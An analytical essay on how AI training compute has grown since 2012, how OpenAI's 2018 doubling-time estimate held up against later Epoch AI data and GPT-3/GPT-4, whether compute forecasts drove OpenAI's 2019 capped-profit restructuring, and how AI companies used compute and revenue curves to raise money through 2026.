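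The growth rate after the bend depends heavily on AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two versions of DeepMind's Go program that appear in the data within a day of each other in October 2017. Compute grew 4.2x a year after the bend without them (3.6x to 4.9x) and 3.3x with them (2.8x to 4.1x). Both points are very high and fall just before the bend, so including them raises the point where the two trend lines meet, which makes the earlier line steeper and the later one flatter. Over five years, 4.2x a year multiplies compute by about 1,300, and 3.3x by about 390.

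Epoch AI left both AlphaGo systems out of its preferred estimate because they were unusual: they learned by playing simulated games, and most of their training compute went into generating those games. Excluding them is reasonable for estimating how ordinary models grow, but less suitable for estimating how large the largest run might be, because that run could also be exceptional. The later growth rates also depend on the shape of the fitted trend. When Epoch AI allowed a jump in the trend, the rates rose to 4.8x without the AlphaGo systems and 4.4x with them. The slowdown is therefore well supported, but its size is uncertain.

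Epoch AI tentatively suggested a cause. Until about 2018, experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly on modest clusters. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to get. If this is right, OpenAI measured the trend during a one-time catch-up, which is close to what Hernandez suggested about idle gaming and cloud hardware.

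The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year from June 2017 to May 2024, close to the 2018 rate, partly because language models were catching up with the largest systems in any field. The ten largest language models caught up around mid-2020, and their growth then slowed to about 5x a year. A planner who extrapolated the faster rate would have overestimated how quickly the frontier was growing.

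| Estimate | Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2018) | 15 well-known results | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5x |
| Lyzhov | record holders | 2017–2020 | over 24 months | under 1.4x |
| Heim | 45 systems | 2012–mid-2021 | 6.2 months | 3.8x |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 ordinary systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3x |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 very large systems | late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3x |
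| Epoch AI | top ten at release | 2010–May 2024 | 5.0 months | 5.3x |
| Epoch AI | top ten, without AlphaGo outliers | 2018–May 2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2x |
| Epoch AI | top ten, with AlphaGo outliers | 2018–May 2024 | 7.0 months | 3.3x |

### Extending the 2018 trend to GPT-3 and GPT-4

The practical cost of using the old rate shows up when it is extended to models that came later. AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2017. At a 3.4-month doubling, the largest model m months later should take

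1.6 × 10^23 × 2^(m/3.4) FLOP

GPT-3 came 31.3 months after AlphaGo Zero, so the formula multiplies AlphaGo Zero's compute by about 590 and predicts 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-3 actually used 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so the prediction was about 300 times too high. GPT-4 came 64.9 months after AlphaGo Zero, so the formula multiplies compute by about 560,000 and predicts 9 × 10^28 FLOP. That is about 4,500 times Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

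Much of this error comes from the starting point. AlphaGo Zero lay far above the trendline for most other results, so starting from it inflates the forecast for every later year. The trendline that Lohn and Musser used passes through 20,000 petaflop/s-days at GPT-3's release, which is only 5.5 times too high. Extended to GPT-4, it gives 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about 80 times too high. The forecast that starts from AlphaGo Zero is about 55 times higher than the trendline at both dates, because both use the same growth rate. In each forecast, the overshoot grows about fifteenfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, entirely because that rate is too high.

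Amodei and Hernandez did not forecast as far ahead as GPT-4, which came out almost five years after their post. GPT-3 is a fairer test because it came out two years after the post, and the trend had already failed to hold by then. Brockman's five-year forecast to Congress, however, did extend to GPT-4's release.

Training compute grew about 43 million-fold in the ten and a half years from AlexNet to GPT-4, doubling every five months, or 5.4x a year. This is almost exactly Epoch AI's frontier rate since 2010. The 2018 estimate looks less strange over this longer span, because the period OpenAI measured ended at a peak that growth at the long-run rate took years to reach again.

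AlphaGo Zero's place as the peak is now in doubt. Epoch AI's current table of notable models lists it at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 250 times lower than the figure used in the calculations above, and ranks it below Google's 2016 translation system. The table includes no explanation for the change, but the new figure may leave out the simulated games. With the lower figure, compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero doubled every 5.8 months instead of every 3.3.

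Extrapolating from the lower figure with the old 3.4-month doubling time gives 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, which is nearly right. The agreement means little, because the 3.4-month doubling time came from a dataset that included the higher figure. But the comparison shows that a decision about what counts as training can change a compute trend as much as several years of new data.

### Where the trend stood in 2026

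Later evidence on language models has been fairly steady. Epoch AI's November 2026 figure is growth of 5x a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months, and its summary of key findings gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The sample consists of language models that were among the five largest when they were released. An earlier version of the sample, described in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, had 42 models. Epoch AI's 2024 figure covered the ten largest models of any kind, so its definition of the frontier had changed.

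Companies publish much less about training than they did in 2018, so the recent data points are rougher. Epoch AI groups its estimates by whether they could be off by a factor of up to 3, 10 or 30. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the record grew about 4.2x a year, which is inside the interval. A larger run would be missing from the data if nobody outside the company could estimate its compute.

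A much higher figure circulated in May 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions' *The 44x Problem* said Epoch AI had found that frontier training compute grew about 44x a year between 2023 and 2026, compared with 3.8x from 2010 to 2022. It called this a break in the trend and advised companies to treat their AI compliance plans as out of date, but acknowledged that it had no working link to the data. Another Tech Jacks Solutions article described the 44x figure as growth in the median frontier model.

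Epoch AI's own pages contradict the claimed growth of 44x a year, which would multiply compute by about 85,000 over three years. If the largest known run in 2026 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, frontier models in 2023 would have used at most 6 × 10^21, less than Google's translation system used in 2016. GPT-4 used more than 3,000 times that limit in 2023. The same limit applies if the figure describes the median model, because a median cannot exceed the largest model. Epoch AI's growth rate for notable models since 2010 is 4.4x a year, so the 44x may be a misplaced decimal point, though that is a guess.

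### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

As the trend has become steadier, it has become less clear how well training compute indicates a model's capability. OpenAI had expected training compute to track the power of the best models, and had increased it about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, even though Epoch AI thinks it took less compute to train.

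Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how companies allocate training compute. Pre-training teaches a model to predict a vast amount of text, and post-training refines it for particular kinds of task, for example by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Developers then found methods that made extra post-training far more productive. These methods are used in "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering.

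Epoch AI estimated that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold with no loss of performance. In its rough, illustrative example, a developer spends $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, while post-training stays at $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, high-quality data and time. Epoch AI thinks competition, especially from Anthropic's models in coding, made the delay unattractive.

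Training compute counts only the final run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, and it estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. A company can therefore use more chips while its best model's training compute falls. It is also unclear what counts as part of a run. If a large model generates training data for a smaller one, an analyst has to decide whether to count the large model's training toward the smaller model's total, a question similar to the one about AlphaGo's simulated games.

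The largest models are also no longer as reliably the best ones. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of 5x a year would have meant about 56 times. The 5x trend still held because it follows the most compute-intensive models, some of which, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller rivals. The trend is therefore still somewhat reliable for forecasting how much hardware large runs will need, but much less reliable for forecasting how capable the leading model will be.

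Epoch AI expected the gap to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months, and at that rate post-training would soon make up a large share of a training run. Tripling it would then be nearly as expensive as tripling the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though it said shortages of data or suitable training problems could prevent this.

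### Seven months or nine?

Estimates of hardware capacity went through a similar revision in 2026. In January, Epoch AI reported that global AI computing capacity had doubled every seven months since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a digest of the finding, gives growth of 3.3x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. In October, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI reported that capacity had doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5x a year, as listed in the organization's *AI scaling*.

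The January and October estimates both measure quarterly sales in H100-equivalents, although January's headline refers to "computing capacity", which suggests the total stock of chips, and October's to "new" capacity. Luke Emberson writes in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the January trend was fitted to "the quarterly quantities of AI compute sold". The distinction between stock and sales could matter because the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while after sales growth slows. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January.

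The January estimate is higher mostly because only its fitting window includes 2023, when Epoch AI found roughly 6x growth. One year of 6x growth followed by two of 2.5x multiplies sales by 37.5, an average of 3.35x a year, which is close to the January figure. This only checks the averages, since Epoch AI fitted a line that also included 2022, but the two findings are consistent. By January 2026, growth had probably been at the slower rate for two years.

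The 90% interval from January 2026 did not include growth of 2.5x a year. It measured uncertainty about the average rate since 2022, but someone planning chip purchases that month needed the current rate. Over three years, quarterly sales would grow 36-fold at 3.3x a year and 16-fold at 2.5x.

October's figure may also need revising. Epoch AI saw some sign of a further slowdown in growth, but it was not statistically significant and may have reflected a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet booked sales of its new Rubin chips. A few days later, Epoch AI reported that the total computing power of the chips shipped by Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, had doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

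## Did the compute trend cause OpenAI's change to a capped-profit company?

In March 2019 OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, moved most of its staff into a new "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP. Investors could earn only a limited multiple of the money they put in, set at 100 times for the first investors. Any returns above the limit belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. In its announcement, *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) explained that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise more capital and still serve its mission.

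OpenAI announced its change to a capped-profit company ten months after Amodei and Hernandez published their analysis of compute growth, but its leaders had begun planning a for-profit company ten months before the analysis came out. They did so largely because they expected to need exponentially more hardware, a belief they held before OpenAI had published any doubling time.

Most of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and its largest early donor, brought against the company, Brockman and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects private messages released in court and others that OpenAI published in its own defense. Both sides released what suited them, and some passages are blacked out, but the messages from 2017 were written years before the lawsuit, so the people writing them weren't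 trying to win it.

### A plan older than the published trend

In February 2016 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, thought that AI was out of reach because the field lacked key ideas, and that ideas came from top people. He told Elon Musk that large clusters of machines were worth having but played "a less important role". Early the next year OpenAI's leaders changed their minds. *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a post from March 2024, reports that OpenAI began calculating how much compute artificial general intelligence (AGI) might take and concluded that it would need billions of dollars a year (OpenAI, 2024). A second post, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, links the change to OpenAI's finding that a program to play the video game Dota needed far more compute than expected (OpenAI, 2024).

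Sutskever explained the new view in an update to Musk on June 12, 2017. He attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. Extra machines used to let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but not bigger ones, so a university could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment, 100 times bigger than one machine could run in a similar time. The smallest competitive cluster, he wrote, was therefore 10 to 100 times larger than before. He wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months.

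A month later, in an email titled "The business of building AGI", he forecast that deep learning hardware would speed up 10x a year for the next four to five years, because designers were building highly parallel chips that suited neural networks. He asked for 5,000 GPUs instead of 600. He wrote that OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially every year, but could probably build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. He supported this with recent examples rather than a series of measurements or a fitted line. For instance, a Google project had used about a hundred times the usual compute to design a classifier, and Facebook had a method for spreading one training run over 256 GPUs.

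Sutskever estimated that the GPUs in the immediate request would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5-6 million to run for a year, while the nonprofit raised roughly $135 million from Musk and other donors over its life. OpenAI needed a different kind of organization only because it expected its spending to grow.

The talks about structure began the next day, when Brockman met Musk to discuss combining OpenAI with Cerebras, a chip start-up, and the conversation turned to legal form. By Brockman's account that evening, Musk said that a nonprofit had been the right choice early on but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Sutskever listed designing "the for-profit structure" among OpenAI's next tasks. The for-profit plan thus came out of an attempt to secure hardware. By late August Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the outset,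 because they thought the data center alone would cost that much.

The plan then failed in a dispute over control. Musk wanted 50-60% of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman wrote that his terms could leave one person in absolute control of AGI. Musk ended the discussions within minutes, and two days later the others said they would continue as a nonprofit.

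They kept looking for money. In November they estimated that they would need at most $150 million for 2018 and eventually $10 billion. In January 2018 they considered raising the $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens, but they and Musk soon gave up the idea. Musk told them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", proposed attaching it to his car company, Tesla, and left the board in February.

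OpenAI published "AI and compute" on May 16, 2018, too late for the published figure to have prompted either the for-profit plan or the cap on investors' returns. The structure OpenAI eventually adopted first appears in a message of March 25 from Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk. She reported that Altman was working on a way for four or five large companies to invest with their returns capped at 50 times their investment. On April 23 she added that he had confirmed the plan, which would use an unusual kind of subsidiary, and that he hoped to close a first round within four to six weeks. A draft of "AI and compute" may have circulated inside OpenAI earlier, but the released messages contain no mention of one.

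It could still have helped OpenAI carry out the plan. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Nine days later Musk replied that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Altman had settled the outline of the new structure eight months before this reply, though people often cite it as what prompted the change. On March 6, 2019, Altman wrote that OpenAI had created the company, closed its first funding round and begun discussing an investment of several billion dollars.

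### How the 2017 forecasts turned out

Sutskever's July email contains enough dates and quantities to check its predictions against what happened. For chips, the simplest check is to compare the V100, Nvidia's newest data center GPU when he wrote, with the H100 of 2022. Peak speed at half precision, a number format common in AI training, rose from about 125 trillion operations a second to about 990 trillion.

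| Forecast in July 2017 | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning hardware speeds up 10x a year, or 10,000x to 100,000x in all | 2021–2022 | Nvidia's leading chip sped up about 8x in five years |
| Robotics "completely solved" | 2020 | No |
| AI proves a long-standing open theorem | 2020 | Not by then |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | 2020 | Not by then |
| Convincing chatbots, though none that passes the Turing test | 2020 | Partly; ChatGPT came in November 2022 |
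| Enough compute for a real chance of AGI overnight, then 2–4 years to find the algorithm | 2023–2025 | No AGI by OpenAI's own definition |
| AGI for less than $10 billion of hardware | No date | OpenAI expected to spend five times that on compute in 2026 alone |

An eightfold gain in five years is about 1.5x a year. Sutskever stressed parallel machines, so a more generous reading is that "hardware" meant whole clusters. But the compute used in the largest training runs did not grow tenfold a year either. At the 4.2x a year that Epoch AI measured after 2018, it would have grown about 1,300-fold in five years, compared with the forecast 100,000-fold.

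The cost estimate was probably wrong for the same reason. If chips had become 100,000 times faster at the same price, $10 billion would have bought an enormous amount of computation. They became only eight times faster, so OpenAI had to buy far more of them. A more accurate forecast of chip speed would therefore have strengthened the case for raising money.

Sutskever was right that spending would have to grow exponentially. Brockman testified in Musk v. Altman in May 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending had risen from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026. That is an average of 2.3x a year, much slower than the 11.5x a year that OpenAI had measured for compute in 2018, but spending still reached a level that no donor could have covered.

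### How the doubling time entered the story

In the best-known account of the change, the journalist Karen Hao's February 2020 article on OpenAI for MIT Technology Review, the trend was part of the cause. Hao reported that Brockman and a few colleagues began drafting a path to AGI in March 2017. As they studied the field, they concluded that they could not afford to remain a nonprofit, because the compute behind other laboratories' breakthroughs was doubling every 3.4 months. Brockman told her that OpenAI had to match or exceed that growth "in order to stay relevant".

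The emails support Hao on the date and the motive, but the doubling time must be a later addition. The chart behind it relied on results from late 2017, and the 2018 post originally gave a different figure, 3.5 months. Sutskever's figure of 10x a year corresponds to a doubling every 3.6 months, so the two are easy to confuse. But he was predicting how fast hardware would improve, while Amodei and Hernandez measured how much compute researchers had used. By 2020, people at OpenAI were apparently using the 2018 statistic to explain a decision made in 2017.

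Hao returned to the subject in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). It draws on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees, as well as company memos and Slack messages, though the company gave her little direct access (The Nation, 2025). The book calls the compute trend "OpenAI's Law", by analogy with Moore's law. Wink (2025) writes in reading notes on the book that OpenAI's leaders wanted to follow the law "maniacally". If laboratories buy chips to follow such a law, it becomes partly self-fulfilling.

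Hao does not treat the trend as the only source of this ambition. In IBM's interview *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, she says OpenAI's leaders believed in scale for different reasons. Sutskever believed that a large enough neural network with enough data would develop humanlike intelligence, while Altman saw exponential growth as the quickest way to dominate the field. Sutskever's belief would have justified larger and larger training runs even if no other laboratory had been expanding, so the chart would have confirmed what he already thought.

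Of OpenAI's own documents, the draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk on March 6, 2019 comes closest to citing the trend. It gives "the exponential growth of compute investments in the field" as the reason OpenAI needed to scale faster than planned. In the version published five days later, OpenAI instead wrote that it had learned from experience that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computational power. The reason for the edit is not public. Neither version gives a doubling time, and both were written as public explanations of a decision OpenAI had already made.

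There is even less sign that a trend figure persuaded Microsoft, which announced its $1 billion investment in July 2019. It had been courting OpenAI since 2016, when it offered $60 million of cloud computing for $10 million and at first asked OpenAI to promote its products in return. According to Wink's notes on Hao's book, a demonstration of GPT-2 persuaded Bill Gates to approve the later investment. The investment did affect the trend, however. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided, and researchers then used GPT-3 as one of the data points for estimating how fast compute was growing.

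### Google, pay, control and money

OpenAI's rivalry with Google predated any concern about hardware. When Altman first proposed the laboratory to Musk in May 2015, he said it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build AI first. That November, Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion of funding because the planned $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In *AI Generated Business*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Merchant (2024) argues that OpenAI was from the start partly a way to hold back Google.

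This rivalry could have justified raising a large sum even without any growth in compute. In July 2017, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories, had about 100,000 GPUs, more than 160 times OpenAI's 600. At the price implied by his own request, about $2,700 each, a single purchase to match them would have cost some $270 million, twice what the nonprofit ever raised. But OpenAI's leaders did not regard the gap as fixed. Musk's claim that OpenAI would fail without billions every year makes sense only if Google was going to keep expanding, so in his case the fear of Google and the expectation of growth were hard to separate.

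OpenAI also needed money to pay staff. The day it launched in December 2015, Altman proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 because DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers. New recruits in 2016 got $175,000 plus a $125,000 bonus, which they could take as stock in other companies because a nonprofit has no shares to give. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI lost people "pretty much only on comp", and he proposed growing from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. At the 2016 rates, 900 people would cost $270 million a year, not counting chips. The 2019 announcement listed "startup-like equity" for employees as one purpose of the new company. The need to pay staff is a strong alternative explanation for the switch to a company that could issue equity, and it would hold even if compute had not grown. However, Brockman's hiring plan was part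 of an expansion that the leaders justified mainly by hardware.

The struggle over control explains the timing and form of the change better than beliefs about compute do. Musk had suggested an ordinary corporation beside the nonprofit as early as November 2015, before OpenAI launched. The leaders' view of hardware hardly changed between July 2017 and April 2018, but in that time they considered a for-profit company under Musk, a merger with Tesla, a better-funded nonprofit, a sale of tokens and capped equity. A forecast that OpenAI needs $10 billion does not favor any one of these. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote to Musk in January 2018 that compute was probably necessary for AGI and perhaps sufficient, and that OpenAI could not raise money on Google's scale. He concluded that OpenAI should join Tesla. Brockman and Sutskever also expected OpenAI's needs to grow exponentially,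 but according to Brockman's notes, they preferred even a nonprofit to joining Tesla. Musk's departure removed the main obstacle to a for-profit arm, and giving a nonprofit board the final say addressed the fear about control that had ended the talks with him.

Musk's lawyers put forward a less flattering motive. They quoted Brockman's private notes of November 2017, in which he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer passages and argues that the second remark concerned accepting Musk's terms and then breaking them. In those passages, Brockman ranks a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding" as the second choice. The letter of September 2017 is harder to dismiss, because Brockman and Sutskever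 admitted in it that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They also offered in it to give up their equity to keep working with Musk.

Miller (2026), in *The Evolution of OpenAI*, values Brockman's stake at about $30 billion. That doesn't show how much he expected to gain in 2017, when, according to his own notes, Musk warned that donors would run from a $10 billion target. Altman told Musk in a 2022 message that he had never held equity, though Wink's notes on Hao's book say he had an indirect interest through the start-up investor Y Combinator. Personal gain probably made a for-profit company more attractive to at least two of the people choosing it, but it explains little about why they thought they needed billions.

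The trial ended without a ruling on why OpenAI's leaders had acted as they did, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had brought his claims too late.

The change also required willing investors. Merchant points to a decade of cheap capital in which investors had grown used to backing ambitious start-ups that lost money. At a public event in May 2019, Altman said that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had "no idea" how it might do so. He planned to build a generally intelligent system and ask it how to earn a return. A year earlier, Zilis had reported that the large companies interested in investing seemed willing "just for access reasons". Neither source suggests that the first investors considered the growth rate of compute.

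### Would a slower trend have changed the decision?

In notes from November 2017, Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for all purposes in 2018. As a rough test, the table extends that sum at several growth rates, assuming for simplicity that the whole budget grows at that rate. It ignores falling chip prices, which would reduce the faster-growing totals somewhat.

| Yearly growth in need | 2019 | 2020 | Total, 2018–2020 |
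|---|---|---|---|
| None | $150 million | $150 million | $450 million |
| 1.4x (the pace of Moore's law) | $210 million | $294 million | $654 million |
| 4x | $600 million | $2.4 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 11.5x (OpenAI's 2018 figure) | $1.7 billion | $19.8 billion | $21.7 billion |

In September 2017 OpenAI's leaders disagreed about how much they could raise as a nonprofit. Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. The higher estimate might have covered flat spending and perhaps growth at the pace of Moore's law, but Altman's would have covered neither. With growth of 4x a year, OpenAI would have needed $3 billion, far more than either estimate. Growth of 11.5x a year would have raised that to $22 billion, but it would not have changed the choice of structure,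 because donations would already have fallen far short at 4x.

The decision therefore depended on the belief that OpenAI's compute needs would grow quickly for years, and hardly at all on the exact rate. If Amodei and Hernandez had reported that compute doubled every six months, as Epoch AI later estimated, rather than every 3.4 months, OpenAI would still have had the same reason to look for investors. If its leaders had kept Sutskever's 2016 view that people and ideas mattered more than clusters, they might still have wanted equity to pay researchers, but they would have had no reason to set a target of $10 billion.

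Even at the faster rates, OpenAI did not have to change its structure immediately. In the notes that gave the $150 million ceiling, Brockman wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". OpenAI remained a nonprofit for another sixteen months.

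## How have AI companies used growth curves to raise money and order capacity since 2020?

In 2017 OpenAI's leaders expected to eventually need about $10 billion of hardware. By October 2026 Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, had committed to spending more than fifty times as much. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had co-written OpenAI's 2018 analysis of compute growth.

AI companies seeking large sums usually pointed to exponential growth, at first in compute and later in revenue. In 2023 Anthropic told investors how much compute its next model would take. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both showing how fast their revenue was growing and how it compared with their compute. Unlike compute, which a company can increase by spending money, revenue grows only if customers pay.

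| Date | Sum | Growth shown | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Anthropic seeks up to $5 billion over two years | A model ten times more capable, trained with 10^25 FLOP | Amazon and Google promise up to $6 billion by October |
| January 2025 | OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce $500 billion for Stargate | None | The joint venture stalls, but building goes ahead under other contracts |
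| September 2025 | Anthropic raises $13 billion | Annualized revenue up from $1 billion to $5 billion in eight months | A valuation of $183 billion |
| October 2025 | OpenAI restructures, with $1.4 trillion of commitments | Revenue of $20 billion a year rising to hundreds of billions by 2030 | A reported target of $600 billion by 2030 |
| October 2026 | Anthropic files to sell shares to the public | Revenue per dollar of compute up from $0.40 to $2.08 in five quarters | Share sales worth $119.5 billion |

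Annualized revenue, also called the run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It is therefore a small extrapolation in itself.

### The 2023 pitch

TechCrunch obtained the slides from Anthropic's 2023 funding round, and Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* reprints the main figures. Anthropic sought up to $5 billion over two years and planned to spend $1 billion within 18 months on "Claude-Next", a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day. It estimated that training would take on the order of 10^25 FLOP, and it told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later.

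Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had already used twice that much compute. OpenAI had released it only weeks before TechCrunch's report and had not disclosed the figure. Anthropic was therefore asking for money to reach a level that a rival had already passed, which shows how hard it was to extrapolate compute growth at the frontier when companies no longer published such figures.

The pitch was mostly about rivalry and didn't depend on an exact growth rate. If an early lead compounds, investors should hurry whether compute is growing 3x or 10x a year. The prediction that early leads compound has not held up well, at least commercially. Anthropic earned far less than OpenAI in 2024 but reportedly overtook it in 2026.

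### Stargate and the $1.4 trillion

In January 2025 President Trump announced that OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank would spend $500 billion on American data centers under the name Stargate. The partners promised jobs and American leadership in AI but gave no growth rate to explain the sum.

Thirteen months later, the technology news site The Information reported that the project had stalled, according to The Financial News' *U.S. AI Data Center Project 'Stargate' Still Not Up and Running* (2026). The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* says the joint venture had hired no staff and was not actively developing any data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners* describes a three-way struggle in which OpenAI at first wanted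 to own the data centers itself to avoid depending on outside cloud companies.

But only the joint company had stalled. Construction in Abilene, Texas, had begun in June 2024, before Trump announced Stargate. Builders broke ground on another site in Milam County, Texas, in October 2025. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and SoftBank reached a compromise over the second site, under which OpenAI signed a long lease and controls the design, while a SoftBank subsidiary develops and owns the site. OpenAI also bought capacity from Amazon, Google, the chipmaker AMD and Cerebras. As in 2017, the people involved agreed that OpenAI needed much more compute but disagreed about who would control it.

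In October 2025, OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (the "b-corp" of Brockman's 2017 notes) that places no limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and about 26% of the shares. On the day of the change, Altman put OpenAI's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion for a little over 30 gigawatts of capacity, measured by the electric power that data centers can draw. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

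Spending on that scale made capped returns harder to sell to investors, but an existing contract better explains the timing of OpenAI's restructuring. In March 2025, SoftBank had agreed to lead a $40 billion investment that would shrink if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. That deadline did not depend on how fast compute grew.

The $1.4 trillion depended on a revenue forecast. Altman defended it in November 2025 by saying that OpenAI would end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion and reach hundreds of billions by 2030. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to him in January that OpenAI had reportedly committed more than a trillion dollars without yet turning a profit, and asked for assurances that it would not seek a federal bailout.

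CNBC reported in February that OpenAI was now telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, with revenue above $280 billion in that year. Altman's $1.4 trillion total covered about eight years. Spread evenly, it would mean about $875 billion of spending by the end of 2030, so $600 billion looks like a real cut, unless most of the payments had always been due late in the eight years.

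The revenue forecast was cautious compared with OpenAI's past growth. Revenue had been tripling each year, and five more years of tripling would have taken it from $20 billion to nearly $4.9 trillion. The forecast of $280 billion implied growth of 1.7x a year. OpenAI's planners evidently expected a sharp slowdown and still concluded that they needed hundreds of billions of dollars of hardware.

### Revenue that follows compute

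Anthropic had switched to a revenue curve by September 2025. When it raised $13 billion that month, Anthropic (2025) reported that its annualized revenue had grown from about $1 billion to over $5 billion in eight months. That is a doubling every 3.4 months, coincidentally the same rate OpenAI reported for training compute in 2018.

Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's ability to serve customers, as measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute". Capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Revenue was therefore about $10 billion per gigawatt in all three years. Friar added that more compute would have brought faster growth.

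Three data points are weak evidence that more compute causes more revenue. Any two quantities that triple every year keep a constant ratio, even if they are unrelated. The influence also runs both ways, since revenue pays for compute, as Friar's description of a "flywheel" implies. Gigawatts are an imperfect measure of compute because newer chips do more calculation for the same power. OpenAI's computing power probably grew faster than its electricity use, in which case its revenue per unit of compute fell.

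Anthropic's accounts fit the claim less well. Its compute costs in the second quarter of 2026 were four times those of a year earlier, while its revenue was nearly fifteen times as high, according to an analysis of the company's securities filing (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by mid-2026. Better products and more customers seem to have raised revenue more than extra capacity did. At the start of 2026 Anthropic had roughly 2 gigawatts and $9 billion of annualized revenue, or $4.5 billion a gigawatt, so an investor who applied OpenAI's ratio would have overestimated its revenue by more than a factor of two.

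Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing about 4x a year and OpenAI's about 3x, the same rate Friar gave for OpenAI's capacity. But OpenAI's revenue did not yet cover its compute. Brockman expected the company to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and its annualized revenue in August was a little over $40 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* mentions reports that OpenAI had missed some internal revenue and user targets. Friar responded that the company faced a "vertical wall of demand".

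Friar's emphasis had shifted by August. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) presented software, chips, models and products as a single system whose parts improve one another, and announced the first measured results from Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI designed for its own workloads. If better hardware and software raise the output of each gigawatt, revenue can grow faster than capacity.

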